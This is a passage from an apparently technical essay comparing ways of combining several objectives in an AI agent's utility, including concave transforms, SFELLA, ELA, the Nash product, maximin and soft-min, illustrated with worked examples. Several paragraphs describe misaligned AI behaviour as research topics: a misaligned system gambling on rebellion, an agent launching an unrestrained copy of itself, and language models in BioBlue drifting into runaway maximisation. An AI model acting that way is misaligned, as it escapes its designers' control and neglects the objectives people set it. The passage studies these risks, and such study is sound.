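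Pihlakas wants the weight of safety objectives to grow exponentially as deviations increase. Only transforms with an exponential branch, such as ELA and SFELLA, do this. With the negative square, the effective weight grows only in proportion to the deviation.

### From the plain sum to maximin

The power family contains a whole range of rules. For positive $a$ other than 1,

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-a}}{1-a},$$

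and the logarithm fills the gap at $a = 1$. The effective weight is $x^{-a}$, so doubling a score divides its effective weight by $2^a$. In the ten-hour example the agent balances A and B where an hour on either adds the same amount to the total:

$$3A^{-a} = B^{-a}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{A}{B} = 3^{1/a}.$$

| $a$ | Ratio of A to B | Score vector (A, B) | Plain sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
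| 0 (plain sum) | No finite ratio | (30, 0) | 30 |
| 0.5 | 9 | (22.5, 2.5) | 25 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 3 | (15, 5) | 20 |
| 2 | 1.73 | (11.0, 6.3) | 17.3 |
| 5 | 1.25 | (8.8, 7.1) | 15.9 |
| Approaching infinity (maximin) | 1 | (7.5, 7.5) | 15 |

The designer can therefore move from the plain sum to maximin by changing a single number, and the last column shows how much each step lowers the total score. With the logarithm, (15, 5) is the unique best choice even when the weights are equal.

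Diminishing returns also make weights easier to use. With logarithms, the agent divides its hours in proportion to the weights, so doubling B's weight moves the result from (15, 5) to (10, 6.7), and quadrupling the original weight gives (6, 8). With the plain sum, changing the weights could only switch the result between the extremes of all hours on A and all hours on B.

Concave transforms can also select inefficient compromises. Any member of the power family with $a$ above about 0.24 selects (4, 4) from the options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

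Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, so that they would prefer, for example, a certain \$40 to an even chance of \$100 or nothing. The hope is that a system with the wrong goals would then accept a modest payment rather than gamble on rebellion. An agent with a power-family curve prefers the certain \$40 if twice the utility of \$40 exceeds the utility of \$100, which gives the same threshold as before, $a > 0.24$. But a value just above this threshold gives B little protection in the ten-hour example, where $a = 0.25$ results in (28.9, 0.4).

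In the power family, $a$ also determines whether an objective gets more or less time when it becomes easier to advance. Suppose an hour on A yields 6 points instead of 3. With $a = 0.5$, the agent raises A's share from 7.5 hours to 8.6. With the logarithm, it still spends five hours on each objective. With $a = 2$, it cuts A's share from 3.7 hours to 2.9, because A now reaches an adequate level sooner and the spare time goes to B. A designer who wants the agent to work more on A when tools for A improve should keep $a$ below 1.

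The family works only for scores of zero or higher. At $a = 1$ or above, a score of zero is infinitely bad, so any option that leaves B with nothing ranks below every option that gives both objectives something. SFELLA and ELA avoid this because they map a score of zero to zero, and they also accept negative scores. Smith and colleagues wanted an agent to compare each action with doing nothing, which is easier if a gain always adds to the total and a loss always subtracts from it.

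### What a ceiling changes

The logarithm and ELA both flatten as scores rise, but the logarithm grows without limit while ELA never exceeds 1. The difference is small for modest gains but decisive when there is a loss on one objective.

Suppose A and B both start at zero and B falls below zero. The table shows how far A must rise for the total to recover. The SEBA column treats B as a safety objective and A as a performance objective.

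| B falls from 0 to | Plain sum | SEBA | SFELLA | ELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | No gain is enough |
| −2 | 2 | 4 | 594 | No gain is enough |
| −3 | 3 | 9 | About 190 million | No gain is enough |

Under SFELLA, the fall to −3 subtracts $e^3 - 1$, or about 19.1. A gain in A adds $\ln(1+A)$, so A has to reach $e^{19.1} - 1$, about 190 million, to offset the fall. Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3, so −3 is bad but within the normal range. In most settings, the gain required is therefore large enough to effectively prohibit the trade, although an agent that counts revenue in cents could reach 190 million with less than \$2 million.

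Much of this protection comes from the curve applied to gains. SEBA subtracts only 9 for a fall to −3, and nine points of untransformed performance offset that. If performance also passed through $\ln(1+x)$, offsetting the same 9 would take about 8,100 points. An agent that combines homeostatic penalties with plain, unbounded rewards can still offset any violation with enough reward.

Under ELA, no gain in one objective can offset a large enough loss in another. If B falls from zero to $-d$, the total score drops by $e^d - 1$, while any gain in A from zero raises it by less than 1. No gain in A is therefore enough once $d$ reaches $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), where $e^d - 1 = 1$. A saturating transform thus sets a hard limit on the losses that can be offset, even though the designer never specified one.

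The limit also grows with the number of objectives. If $n$ objectives start from the same score, gains in the other $n - 1$ can together offset any fall of less than $\ln n$ in the last one. Going from two objectives to ten therefore more than triples the limit, from 0.69 to 2.3. A threshold such as "at least 5 of B" does not change with the number of objectives.

A ceiling on gains also makes the agent ignore opportunities. Smith and colleagues tested MORE, an earlier rule that differs from ELA only by a constant and so ranks options identically. In a simulated world with food, drink and gold, they raised the amount of gold the agent got per visit to the gold tile. The MORE agent visited most often when each visit yielded between 0.2 and 0.4 units, and less often at higher yields, because it soon had as much gold as it could use. SFELLA, which has no ceiling on gains, kept responding to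 the larger rewards.

Indifference to further gains is a fault for some objectives but not others. It is sensible for an agent to ignore more food than anyone can eat, but an agent meant to earn money or cure patients should notice when it could do far more. If an open-ended objective like these has a ceiling, the agent passes up further gains. A homeostatic objective, such as food, needs a target so that the agent doesn't overshoot.

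### Choosing the curve and setting the targets

The designer still has to choose the curve, and the choice is a value judgement. In the ten-hour example, moving $a$ from 0.5 to 2 raises B from 2.5 to 6.3 and halves A. Using a weighted sum is also a value judgement, because it assumes a straight line, which few people would defend for food or sleep. Errors in $a$ have gradual effects, whereas a small error in a weight near the tie point moves all ten hours from one objective to the other. But the biological argument is strongest for bodily needs. A designer who applies a logarithm to the number of patients cured assumes that the hundredth should count for less than the first, which nobody has shown.

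A wrong target does more damage than a wrong curve. If someone types 80 instead of 8 as B's target, B stays far below it whatever the agent does, because B can reach only 10. B's effective weight therefore stays so high that all ten hours go to B. The result is (0, 10), even though A's target of 12 was reasonable. Any target of 46 or more for B has the same effect. Pihlakas counts such misspecification among the main risks of the approach, because one wrong target can harm objectives whose targets are correct.

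Even a correct target may be unattainable. In the essay on homeostasis, Pihlakas warns that such an objective could become a "negative utility monster". The phrase adapts Robert Nozick's utility monster, a being that benefits so much from resources that it has a claim on all of them. The negative version takes up all the resources because it is always the furthest from being satisfied. Pihlakas's answer is triage, so the agent or its designers must sometimes give up on an objective. This is sensible, but none of the curves includes it, so someone has to add a separate rule for deciding which objectives to abandon.

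### When penalties take over

Exponential penalties make the problem worse. Suppose a third objective, C, is at −10 and an hour's work raises it by only 0.01. Under SFELLA its effective weight is about 22,000, so an hour on C adds 220 to the total, compared with at most 3 for an hour on A and 1 for an hour on B. If A and B are at zero, C gets more than 400 hours before A gets any, so the objective in the worst condition now crowds out the others.

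An adversary could control the agent by pushing one of its homeostatic measures far out of range, or threatening to, because the agent would drop its other work to restore that measure. Pihlakas acknowledges this risk and another from open-ended goods that can turn negative, such as money when an agent goes into debt. If the penalty for losing money grows exponentially, a large enough debt could outweigh every homeostatic need and bring back the runaway behaviour that the curves were meant to prevent.

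One possible fix is to limit the penalty's slope. If SFELLA's curve continued as a straight line below −3, no effective weight could exceed about 20. An hour on C would then add only 0.2, and an agent with ten hours, starting with A and B at zero, would bring them to about (14, 4) before spending its last hour or so on C. Unlike a cap on fixed weights, this cap on effective weight applies only when an objective falls below −3. However, it gives somewhat weaker protection against very large losses.

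Pihlakas argues that safety checks should have diminishing returns too, because an agent with an extreme safety objective might spend unlimited resources checking that it has never harmed anyone, and nobody would build or fund such an agent. This conflicts with strict priority for safety.

### Paralysis and constant switching

An agent that weighs losses heavily may refuse to act. Suppose an action raises nine objectives from 0 to 10 and lowers a tenth from 0 to −4. The sum rises by 86, so an agent that weights the objectives equally would act. Under SFELLA, the gains add about 21.6 and the loss subtracts about 53.6, so the agent does nothing. If the loss were 3 instead of 4, it would act.

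A useful action is more likely to hurt at least one objective when there are more of them. If an action has an independent 5% chance of seriously harming each of 50 objectives, the chance that it seriously harms at least one is 92%. Smith and colleagues call the result decision paralysis, in which doing nothing scores better than every available action.

To remedy this paralysis, they propose that the agent ask a human for guidance. The agent would compare its decision with what a plain sum would choose, and would ask if the curves had vetoed that choice and it had no other usable plan. It would not need to ask if both rules favoured the same action or both favoured inaction, so people would see only the cases where the choice of aggregation rule made a difference. The remedy assumes that a person is available and understands the trade-off, which becomes harder to guarantee as objectives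 and decisions multiply.

Balancing too finely over time causes a different kind of failure. An agent that always attended to its greatest need could switch between food and water so often that it got too little of both. If each switch in the ten-hour example takes two hours, five switches leave no time for work. Smith and colleagues saw a similar problem in their MORE agent, which crossed between food and drink more often than the SFELLA agent and lost time doing so. Pihlakas proposes letting the agent neglect one need for a while, provided it restores the balance later, but choosing how long requires planning beyond the curve itself.

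### Agents that escape the curve

A mild agent might also build a helper that isn't mild. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin could launch an unrestrained copy of itself to guard the bin by any means. Pihlakas replies that no agent should have only one objective, and that an agent with several would count the helper's side effects against its own goals. This reply works only for side effects that appear among the agent's objectives, because concave curves don't protect anything left out of them, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem showed.

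Pihlakas also acknowledges a risk from competition. Agents that stop at "enough" gather fewer resources than agents that never stop, so they could lose out if other developers keep building the kind that never stops. They might also be too accommodating towards people who want to exploit them. No choice of curve can solve the competition problem, because it depends on what other developers do.

Finally, an agent may understand how its objectives are scored without acting accordingly. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simple long-running tasks that involved holding quantities near a target or balancing open-ended goals with diminishing returns. The models clearly understood the objectives and often behaved sensibly for many steps, but then began to ignore targets or put all their effort into a single objective, even though the feedback showed their score on each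 one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found that these failures resembled runaway maximisation, which diminishing returns should discourage, more than confusion. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

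## The case for multiplying objectives: the Nash product

With the logarithm, the agent in the ten-hour example chooses (15, 5) without any tuning of its weights. Multiplying the scores is an equivalent rule, which economists call the Nash product. It comes from a theory of how two people should share the gains from a deal. That theory gives a reason to use the logarithm that doesn't depend on guessing how quickly returns diminish.

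The Nash product takes each score's distance from its zero point $d_i$, raises it to the power of the objective's weight, and multiplies the results:

$$N(s) = (s_1 - d_1)^{w_1}\,(s_2 - d_2)^{w_2} \cdots (s_n - d_n)^{w_n}.$$

The logarithm of the Nash product is the weighted sum of the terms $\ln(s_i - d_i)$, where $s_i - d_i$ is the distance of score $i$ above its zero point. Since a logarithm increases with its argument, the two forms rank options in the same order as long as every distance is positive. In the logarithmic form, the effective weight of objective $i$ is $w_i/(s_i - d_i)$, its weight divided by its current distance. The product form multiplies all the effective weights by the same factor, so the rate of exchange between objectives is the same.

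In the ten-hour example, with equal weights and zero points of 0, the agent maximises $3t(10 - t)$. (The figures for A and B are again invented illustrations.)

| Hours on A | Score vector (A, B) | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (30, 0) | 0 |
| 7.5 | (22.5, 2.5) | 56.25 |
| 5 | (15, 5) | 75 |
| 2.5 | (7.5, 7.5) | 56.25 |
| 0 | (0, 10) | 0 |

If A becomes a hundred times more productive, every product in the table grows a hundredfold, so the largest still comes from spending five hours on each objective. The agent keeps that split and ends with 1,500 of A and 5 of B.

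### Nash's conditions for a fair bargain

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can both gain by cooperating, such as an employer and a union, and asked what each should expect from the deal. He measured each person's satisfaction by a utility derived from choices between gambles, which has no natural unit or zero. He set the zero at the outcome without cooperation and left the unit arbitrary. The bargainers can agree to toss a coin between deals, so the set of available outcomes is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

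Nash then looked for a rule that picks one outcome from any such set and meets these conditions:

- If some available outcome is better for both people, the rule does not pick the worse one.
- If the situation looks the same when the two people trade places, they gain equally. Nash describes this as equality of bargaining skill.
- If the rule picks an outcome from a large set, it also picks it from any smaller set that still contains it.
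- The result does not depend on the units of either person's utility. Nash builds this into the definition of utility and does not list it as a separate assumption.

Only one rule satisfies all of them, and it picks the outcome with the largest product of the two gains.

The ten-hour example shows why. Suppose the designer measures A in units of 15 points and B in units of 5. A split with $t$ hours on A then scores $(t/5,\ 2 - t/5)$, and swapping A and B leaves the set of available results unchanged. The two scores must therefore be equal. All ten hours must also be used, because any spare hours could improve both scores. That leaves (1, 1), which is (15, 5) in the original units.

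If the set isn't symmetric, Nash rescales the scores so that the outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1). No outcome can then have scores that total more than 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1, the maximum. The set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set in which (1, 1) is the best equal outcome. The rule must pick (1, 1) from the larger set, and therefore from the original set too.

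In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap small possessions without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a total of 17 and a product of 60. The highest total gain from any trade is 18. But in one of the trades that reach 18, Bill gives only the book for the same three items, and Jack gains nothing.

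### From two people to several goals

Some of this reasoning changes when the bargainers are goals inside one agent. Between people, the zero point is the outcome if they fail to agree. A goal cannot refuse a deal, so the designer has to choose the zero point. The designer may also think that some goals matter more than others, and can give those goals larger exponents in the product. This drops the symmetry condition but keeps the other conditions.

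The free choice of units is the hardest condition to carry over from people to goals. Doubling every figure in a person's utility function describes the same preferences, so the unit carries no information, but the unit of a goal's score often does. If A and B count patients cured of two equally serious diseases, then the product's choice of (1,500, 5) is strange, since moving an hour from B to A would cure 299 more people on balance. The argument for the product is much stronger when the goals have no common unit, as with honesty and speed.

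The condition about smaller sets suits a single agent well, though it can be disputed even between people. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) shows that a different set of four axioms leads to a unique solution other than Nash's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the ten-hour example, both rules select (15, 5). Now suppose that A can never exceed 15. The Nash product still selects (15, 5), because the agent has lost only options it would not have chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves to (10, 6.7), which gives A and B each two-thirds of their maximum under the new limit. Nash's proof shows that the product follows from certain conditions, so a designer who rejects one of them can reasonably use another rule.

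Much of the machine learning work on the Nash product still concerns people or separate agents. In *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use it for problems such as sending drivers to districts of a city, where maximising total earnings can leave some drivers without passengers. They prefer the product because maximising it leaves no way to help one driver without hurting another, because the result does not depend on units, and because it penalises inequality less than maximin does.

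In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, Wang and Xu (2026) add up each agent's several kinds of reward using that agent's own weights, then multiply the agents' average totals together. The agents must learn by trial which actions give high rewards. Wang and Xu prove that the total shortfall from the best choice over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for a method that looks only for Pareto-optimal actions. Over 10,000 rounds those are 1,000 and 100, leaving constants aside. Wang and Xu attribute the gap to the fairness requirement. They may be right, but the figures are upper limits on two different kinds of shortfall, so they don't prove that learning under the product must be slower.

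### Proportional gains

The step in Nash's proof about totals above 2 also gives a test for whether an option is the best one. Let $s^*$ be an option with positive scores, and measure all scores from their zero points. On a convex set, $s^*$ maximises the Nash product exactly when every available option $s$ satisfies

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{s_i - s_i^*}{s_i^*} \le 0.$$

Each fraction is the proportional gain or loss on one objective. With equal weights, the condition means that no alternative's percentage gains add up to more than its percentage losses. The left side is the rate at which the sum of logarithms changes as the agent starts to move from $s^*$ towards $s$. If this rate were positive, a small move would be an improvement. Because the logarithm is concave, an option that no small move can improve is the best overall.

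The test fails at (22.5, 2.5), because moving to (15, 5) lowers A by 33% and raises B by 100%. It succeeds at (15, 5), because the percentage gain equals the percentage loss in either direction. Moving to (30, 0) raises A by 100% and lowers B by 100%, and moving to (7.5, 7.5) lowers A by 50% and raises B by 50%.

The test works only if the set of options is convex. Suppose the only options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The Nash product selects (4, 4), which has a product of 16, while the other two have a product of 0. Yet moving from (4, 4) to (10, 0) raises A's score by 150% and lowers B's by only 100%. Because no mixtures of the options are available, the agent cannot move part of the way, and moving all the way reduces the product to zero.

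### Weights as shares of a budget

With a weight of $w$ on A and $1 - w$ on B, the agent maximises $w \ln(3t) + (1 - w)\ln(10 - t)$. The best split satisfies

$$\frac{w}{t} = \frac{1 - w}{10 - t}, \quad \text{so} \quad t = 10w.$$

Under the Nash product, A's weight is its share of the hours, whatever the yields, so a weight cap works as a reader would expect. With A's weight at 0.9, the agent spends nine hours on A and reaches (27, 1). A cap of 0.6 limits A to six hours and gives (18, 4). The same cap had no effect on the plain weighted sum. Here the cap and the soft rule work together, and people can debate the cap by asking whether A should get more than 60% of the agent's time.

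The shares match the weights exactly only under constant returns. Suppose B's score is the square root of the hours spent on it, while A's returns stay constant. With a weight of 0.6, A then gets 7.5 of the 10 hours instead of 6.

The condition on proportional gains still gives a weaker guarantee. If the set is convex, no score is below its zero point and the weights add up to 1, every objective reaches at least its weight's fraction of the most it could have. If an objective fell below that level, switching to the option that is best for it would produce a weighted proportional gain larger than the other objectives' combined losses, which the condition rules out. In the square-root case, B has a weight of 0.4 and could reach 3.16 if it had all ten hours. It is guaranteed 40% of that and gets 1.58, or 50%.

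With two objectives, a cap on A's weight guarantees B some weight. With three or more, it might not, because weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 satisfy a cap of 0.6 but leave the third objective unprotected. A designer who wants to guarantee every objective a fraction of the weight should set a minimum for each.

### Geometric rationality

The post series *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) places the Nash product in a wider family of methods that all tend to maximise a geometric expectation, calculated by averaging logarithms and exponentiating the result. Another member is Kelly betting, in which a gambler stakes the fraction of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of their resulting wealth.

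Garrabrant's argument for the product starts with a problem shared by the sum and maximin. Adding up several people's utilities requires a weight and a unit for each person, and maximising the lowest utility requires a zero point and a unit for each. Garrabrant thinks there is some hope of finding sensible weights and zero points, but has no proposal for the units. If the units are wrong, the sum can give everything to a person whose utilities are enormous numbers, and maximin can give everything to a person whom nothing can please by more than a tiny amount.

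Weights and zero points are enough to solve the problem. If mixtures are available and everyone can gain at once, units can always be chosen so that the same option is best under both the weighted sum and maximin, and that option maximises the Nash product. In the ten-hour example, units of 15 and 5 do this. Every full split of the hours then totals 2, so (15, 5) ties for the largest sum, and it is the only split that raises the lower score to 1.

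This is a neat result, but the units are derived from the solution that maximizes the product, so someone who already has good units has no reason to switch to these. Garrabrant suggests that one might want the product even then, for fairness. That argument is stronger for people than for goals, since it is not obvious that an agent can treat a goal unfairly.

*Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, a post from the same series, applies a related idea to an agent that is unsure which hypothesis about the world is true. It proposes that each hypothesis should influence the agent's choice in proportion to its probability, however large a reward it predicts. This gives some resistance to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes an almost certainly false promise of a reward so large that a plain expected-value calculation favours paying. A's weight has a similar effect in the ten-hour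 example, where A gets no extra time even if its yield rises a hundredfold.

Applied to average scores, the product can violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which a preference between two outcomes should not change when both become parts of the same larger gamble. Garrabrant accepts this, though many decision theorists would not. In Garrabrant's example, Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob gets an 80% chance of a job in California that he would love. The couple now plan to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because Bob already does so well if he gets it. Garrabrant answers the charge of inconsistency by saying that they can keep to the plan afterwards and will not pay to change it. This would make an AI agent harder to predict, because an observer would need to know what the agent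 had once expected as well as its current options.

### What people regard as a fair compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the proposal with the larger product or the larger sum of benefits. Participants imagined a health department with three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, for example by cutting the cost of a medical visit, and picked the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal saved the groups \$1, \$101 and \$101, and another saved each group \$51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

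The main scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101. The two rules disagree in 162 of the 19,657 possible cases, so the researchers sampled 18 of those, along with cases where the rules agree. Some participants saw a bar chart in which area represented the sum, some saw a three-dimensional chart in which volume represented the product, some saw both and some saw neither. Each condition had 102 participants. The researchers also asked language models the same questions, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. The table gives the results for people and for GPT-4, the best-performing model. Random guessing would score 33%.

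| Aid | People choosing the product's option | People choosing the sum's option | People choosing the shared option when the rules agree | GPT-4 choosing the product's option | GPT-4 choosing the shared option when the rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% | 83% | 45% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% | 93% | 65% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% | 90% | 45% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% | 88% | 40% |

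People clearly favoured the product, even with the chart designed to suit the sum. GPT-4 favoured it more strongly and never chose the sum's option. But when both rules selected the same proposal, GPT-4 did better than chance only with the description of volume. It could do both calculations when asked directly, so Moore and colleagues conclude that something other than either rule drove its choices. People without charts did about as badly, which weakens the contrast between people and GPT-4. On a second set, with values from 1 to 101, GPT-4 beat chance in every condition. Newer models may behave differently.

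The study is better evidence against the plain sum than for multiplication as such. People also preferred the product to maximin where the two differed. But at two settings of a moderate penalty for inequality, the penalized sum never disagreed with the product, so the study cannot show which of those two rules people prefer. All the participants lived in the United States, and only 646 of the 3,239 people who tried the chart-reading test passed it. The questions were about groups of people, and Moore and colleagues note that the formulas would be the same for conflicting preferences within one person, though the assumptions behind them might differ.

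They also checked how often the choice of rule matters in existing data. Value Kaleidoscope, the dataset closest to the case of one agent with several goals, lists the values for and against an action, such as a duty to help a friend and a right not to be deceived. The two rules led to different verdicts on about 15% of its 98,694 cases, compared with about 1% in two other datasets. The researchers call all of these rough estimates.

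### Scores at, below and just above zero

The most common complaint about the product is that a single score of zero makes the whole product zero. (30, 0) then ranks no higher than (0, 0), although it is plainly better. Giving the zero-scoring objective a tiny weight doesn't help, since zero to the power of 0.01 is still zero. If the agent has a third objective that it cannot raise above zero today, every split of its ten hours scores zero and the rule gives no guidance.

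Nash avoided this by considering only cases where both people can gain. A designer can similarly have the agent set aside any objective that no option can improve, then multiply the rest. Another remedy is to add a constant $c$ to every score, so that the agent spends $5 + c/3$ hours on A. A constant of 1 barely changes the split, but at 15 or more the agent spends all ten hours on A and B is no longer protected. Moore and colleagues kept every outcome at 1 or higher, so their participants never faced the problem.

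Negative scores are worse because they make the product rank options wrongly. Scores of −3 and −5 multiply to 15, which beats the 12 from scores of 3 and 4. With B stuck at −1, raising A from 1 to 10 lowers the product from −1 to −10, so the agent would do better by neglecting A. The designer could put the zero points below anything the agent might encounter, but this weakens the protection in the same way as a large constant. Alternatively, the agent could reject every option that leaves a score below its zero point, as a bargainer would refuse a deal that is worse than none. Each zero point then works as a threshold, and sometimes no option qualifies. Xu and colleagues and Wang and Xu both restrict rewards to the range from 0 to 1, so many practical scores would need rescaling.

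A score just above zero has a very large effective weight. Raising B from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the product, just as raising A from 15 to 30 would. If an evaluator wrongly records 0.01 instead of 0.02, the error counts as much as losing half of A. Maximizing the product can also lead the agent to spend a lot of time on an objective it can barely improve. If an hour on B yields only 0.01 points, the agent still spends five hours on it and ends at (15, 0.05).

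When the agent divides a budget, the Nash product limits how much of A is given up for B, because B never takes more than its five-hour share. SFELLA's exponential penalties set no such limit. The product also has no such limit when the agent picks from a short list. If the options for (A, B) are (1,000, 0.01) and (20, 1), the product selects the second, giving up 98% of A for less than one point of B.

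The remedy suggested earlier for SFELLA works here too. If each logarithm continues as a straight line below a score of 0.1, no effective weight can exceed 10 when the weights are 1. An hour on the nearly hopeless B then adds at most 0.1 to the total, so the agent spends all ten hours on A. The result with B's normal yield is still (15, 5). The agent now abandons objectives it can barely advance, which is the triage Pihlakas asked for, but someone has to decide where the straight line begins.

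## The case for putting the worst-served objective first: maximin and soft-min

Giving up on an objective that barely responds may be a sensible use of ten hours, but some goals leave no room for it. A delivery drone has to keep its battery charged, stay clear of people and deliver its parcels. Nobody has an agreed figure for how many parcels make up for a near miss, and a fine delivery record does not excuse a drone that drops onto a street with a flat battery. Maximin suits goals like these. It ranks options by their lowest score, so success elsewhere cannot make up for one bad failure:

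$$M(s) = \min(s_1, \dots, s_n).$$

In the ten-hour example (invented, like the other figures for A, B and C below), a split with $t$ hours on A scores the smaller of $3t$ and $10 - t$. Up to 2.5 hours, A has the lower score, and each further hour on it raises the minimum by 3. After that, B has the lower score, and each hour moved to A lowers the minimum by 1. The agent stops at 2.5 hours on A, where both objectives score 7.5.

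Maximin finds the highest threshold that all the objectives can meet at once. This threshold is always feasible, unlike the threshold of 12 for B, so the designer does not have to guess in advance what is feasible. Maximin also gives a simple guarantee, which anyone can check, that no objective scored below 7.5.

If A becomes a hundred times more productive, maximin cuts A's time from 2.5 hours to about two minutes, and both objectives end near 10. The Nash product keeps A at five hours, and A ends at 1,500 and B at 5. Which result is better depends on whether 5 is a failure for B or just a modest success.

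Maximin does not need an exchange rate between objectives, but people must be able to compare their levels. Someone has to judge whether a level of 7.5 is as good for A as for B, or which battery level is as alarming as passing two metres from a pedestrian.

### Ties and weights

Plain maximin depends only on the lowest score, so it ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. A designer could also break ties by the plain total, but this can reverse the ranking. Leximin ranks (4, 8, 8) above (4, 5, 20) because 8 is greater than 5, whereas the totals are 20 and 29.

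Maximin can also have weights. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2024), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization*, give the formula for the weighted maximum, the rule for costs that Kalavadia and colleagues also studied. Specialists call it the Chebyshev form. A robot's route $T$ has costs $f_1(T), \dots, f_n(T)$, and the planner minimises

$$\max_i\, w_i f_i(T) + \rho \sum_i f_i(T),$$

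where $\rho$ is a small positive constant that breaks ties by the total. In one of their examples, a robot has to get past two obstacles by a short route that keeps its distance from both. It can go between the obstacles or around them. A weighted sum finds many routes through the gap but only a few of those around the outside, and no finer tuning of its weights finds the rest. The weighted maximum can reach every Pareto-optimal route.

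When scores are positive, an agent that maximises the smallest $w_i s_i$ can select any Pareto-optimal option $s^*$ if each weight is set to $1/s_i^*$. Every weighted score of $s^*$ is then 1, so an option with a higher minimum would have to beat $s^*$ on every objective, which is impossible. Given the options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), maximin selects (4, 4) even with equal weights, while no weighted sum could select it.

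However, raising one of these weights hurts the objective it applies to. Multiplying B's score by 3 makes B look better served, so the agent gives it less time and the result moves from (7.5, 7.5) to (15, 5). A cap on an objective's weight, meant to limit that objective, therefore helps it. With weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, the result is (1.1, 9.6). Capping A's weight at 0.6, which raises B's to 0.4, gives A more and moves the result to (5.5, 8.2).

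A designer can restore the usual effect, where raising an objective's weight raises its score, by weighting shortfalls instead of scores. The agent then minimises the larger of $w_A(30 - A)$ and $w_B(10 - B)$, where 30 and 10 are the best scores A and B could have. Equal weights give $A = 22.5$ and $B = 2.5$, and doubling B's weight gives $A = 18$ and $B = 4$. The choice between weighting scores and weighting shortfalls matters at least as much as the weights.

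### Smoothing the minimum

Maximin gives the lowest score an effective weight of 1 and every other score an effective weight of 0, with an abrupt switch when two scores cross. Soft-min replaces the switch with a gradual change:

$$S_b(s) = -\frac{1}{b}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-b s_i}\right).$$

The positive number $b$ sets how closely the rule follows the minimum. As $b$ approaches zero, soft-min approaches the ordinary average.

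Soft-min always lies just above the minimum. Let $m$ be the lowest score. The largest term in the sum is $e^{-bm}$, so the sum is at least $e^{-bm}$ and at most $n$ times that. The mean therefore lies between $e^{-bm}/n$ and $e^{-bm}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $-b$ gives

$$m \le S_b(s) \le m + \frac{\ln n}{b}.$$

*On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017) gives the corresponding argument for a smooth maximum, which exceeds the true maximum by at most the same amount.

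Differentiating soft-min gives the effective weight of objective $i$:

$$\frac{\partial S_b}{\partial s_i} = \frac{e^{-b s_i}}{\sum_j e^{-b s_j}}.$$

This is the softmax function, applied to the scores after multiplying each by $-b$. The effective weights are positive and add up to 1. When one objective leads another by one point, the ratio of its weight to the other's is divided by $e^b$. In the ten-hour example, the agent balances A and B when B's effective weight is three times A's, which happens when A leads by $(\ln 3)/b$ points.

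| $b$ | Score vector (A, B) | Most that soft-min can exceed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | (30, 0) | 23.1 |
| 0.1 | (15.7, 4.8) | 6.9 |
| 1 | (8.3, 7.2) | 0.69 |
| 10 | (7.6, 7.5) | 0.07 |
| Approaching infinity (maximin) | (7.5, 7.5) | 0 |

When $b$ is below about 0.037, the soft-min is so soft that it gives all ten hours to A, protecting B no better than a plain sum does.

MORE (Multi-Objective Reward Exponentials), the rule that Smith and colleagues compared with SFELLA, is of this kind. In Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), *Getting Priorities Right*, the formula is

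$$V_{\text{MORE}} = -\sum_i e^{-s_i}.$$

MORE's aggregate score equals $-n\,e^{-S_1(s)}$, which rises whenever $S_1$ rises, so MORE ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as soft-min with $b = 1$. The two methods can rank gambles differently, because MORE averages a curved function of $S_1$ while soft-min averages $S_1$ itself.

Al-Husaini and Rolf use a variant called C-MORE, which subtracts a constant $c_i$ from an objective's score before applying the exponential. The agent then acts as if that objective were $c_i$ points worse off. This multiplies the objective's term by $e^{c_i}$, so a constant of 5 is equivalent to a fixed weight of about 148. In the ten-hour example, giving B that weight moves the result only from (8.3, 7.2) to (4.6, 8.5), whereas under a plain sum, quadrupling B's weight was enough to give it all ten hours.

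They tested C-MORE on a curious agent that also had to survive, a problem in which curiosity could easily crowd out survival. The agent moved around small gridworlds with separate rewards for energy, physical health and visiting unfamiliar squares. The constants were 5 for energy and health and 0 for curiosity. Each method had ten runs of 100,000 steps. The agent that added its rewards explored too much, took unnecessary risks and tended to abandon its survival goals, while the C-MORE agent explored robustly and kept those goals in balance. The worlds were tiny and the designers picked the constants by hand, but the additive agent failed in the way one would expect from a fixed exchange rate between curiosity and health.

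### Does the worst goal take over?

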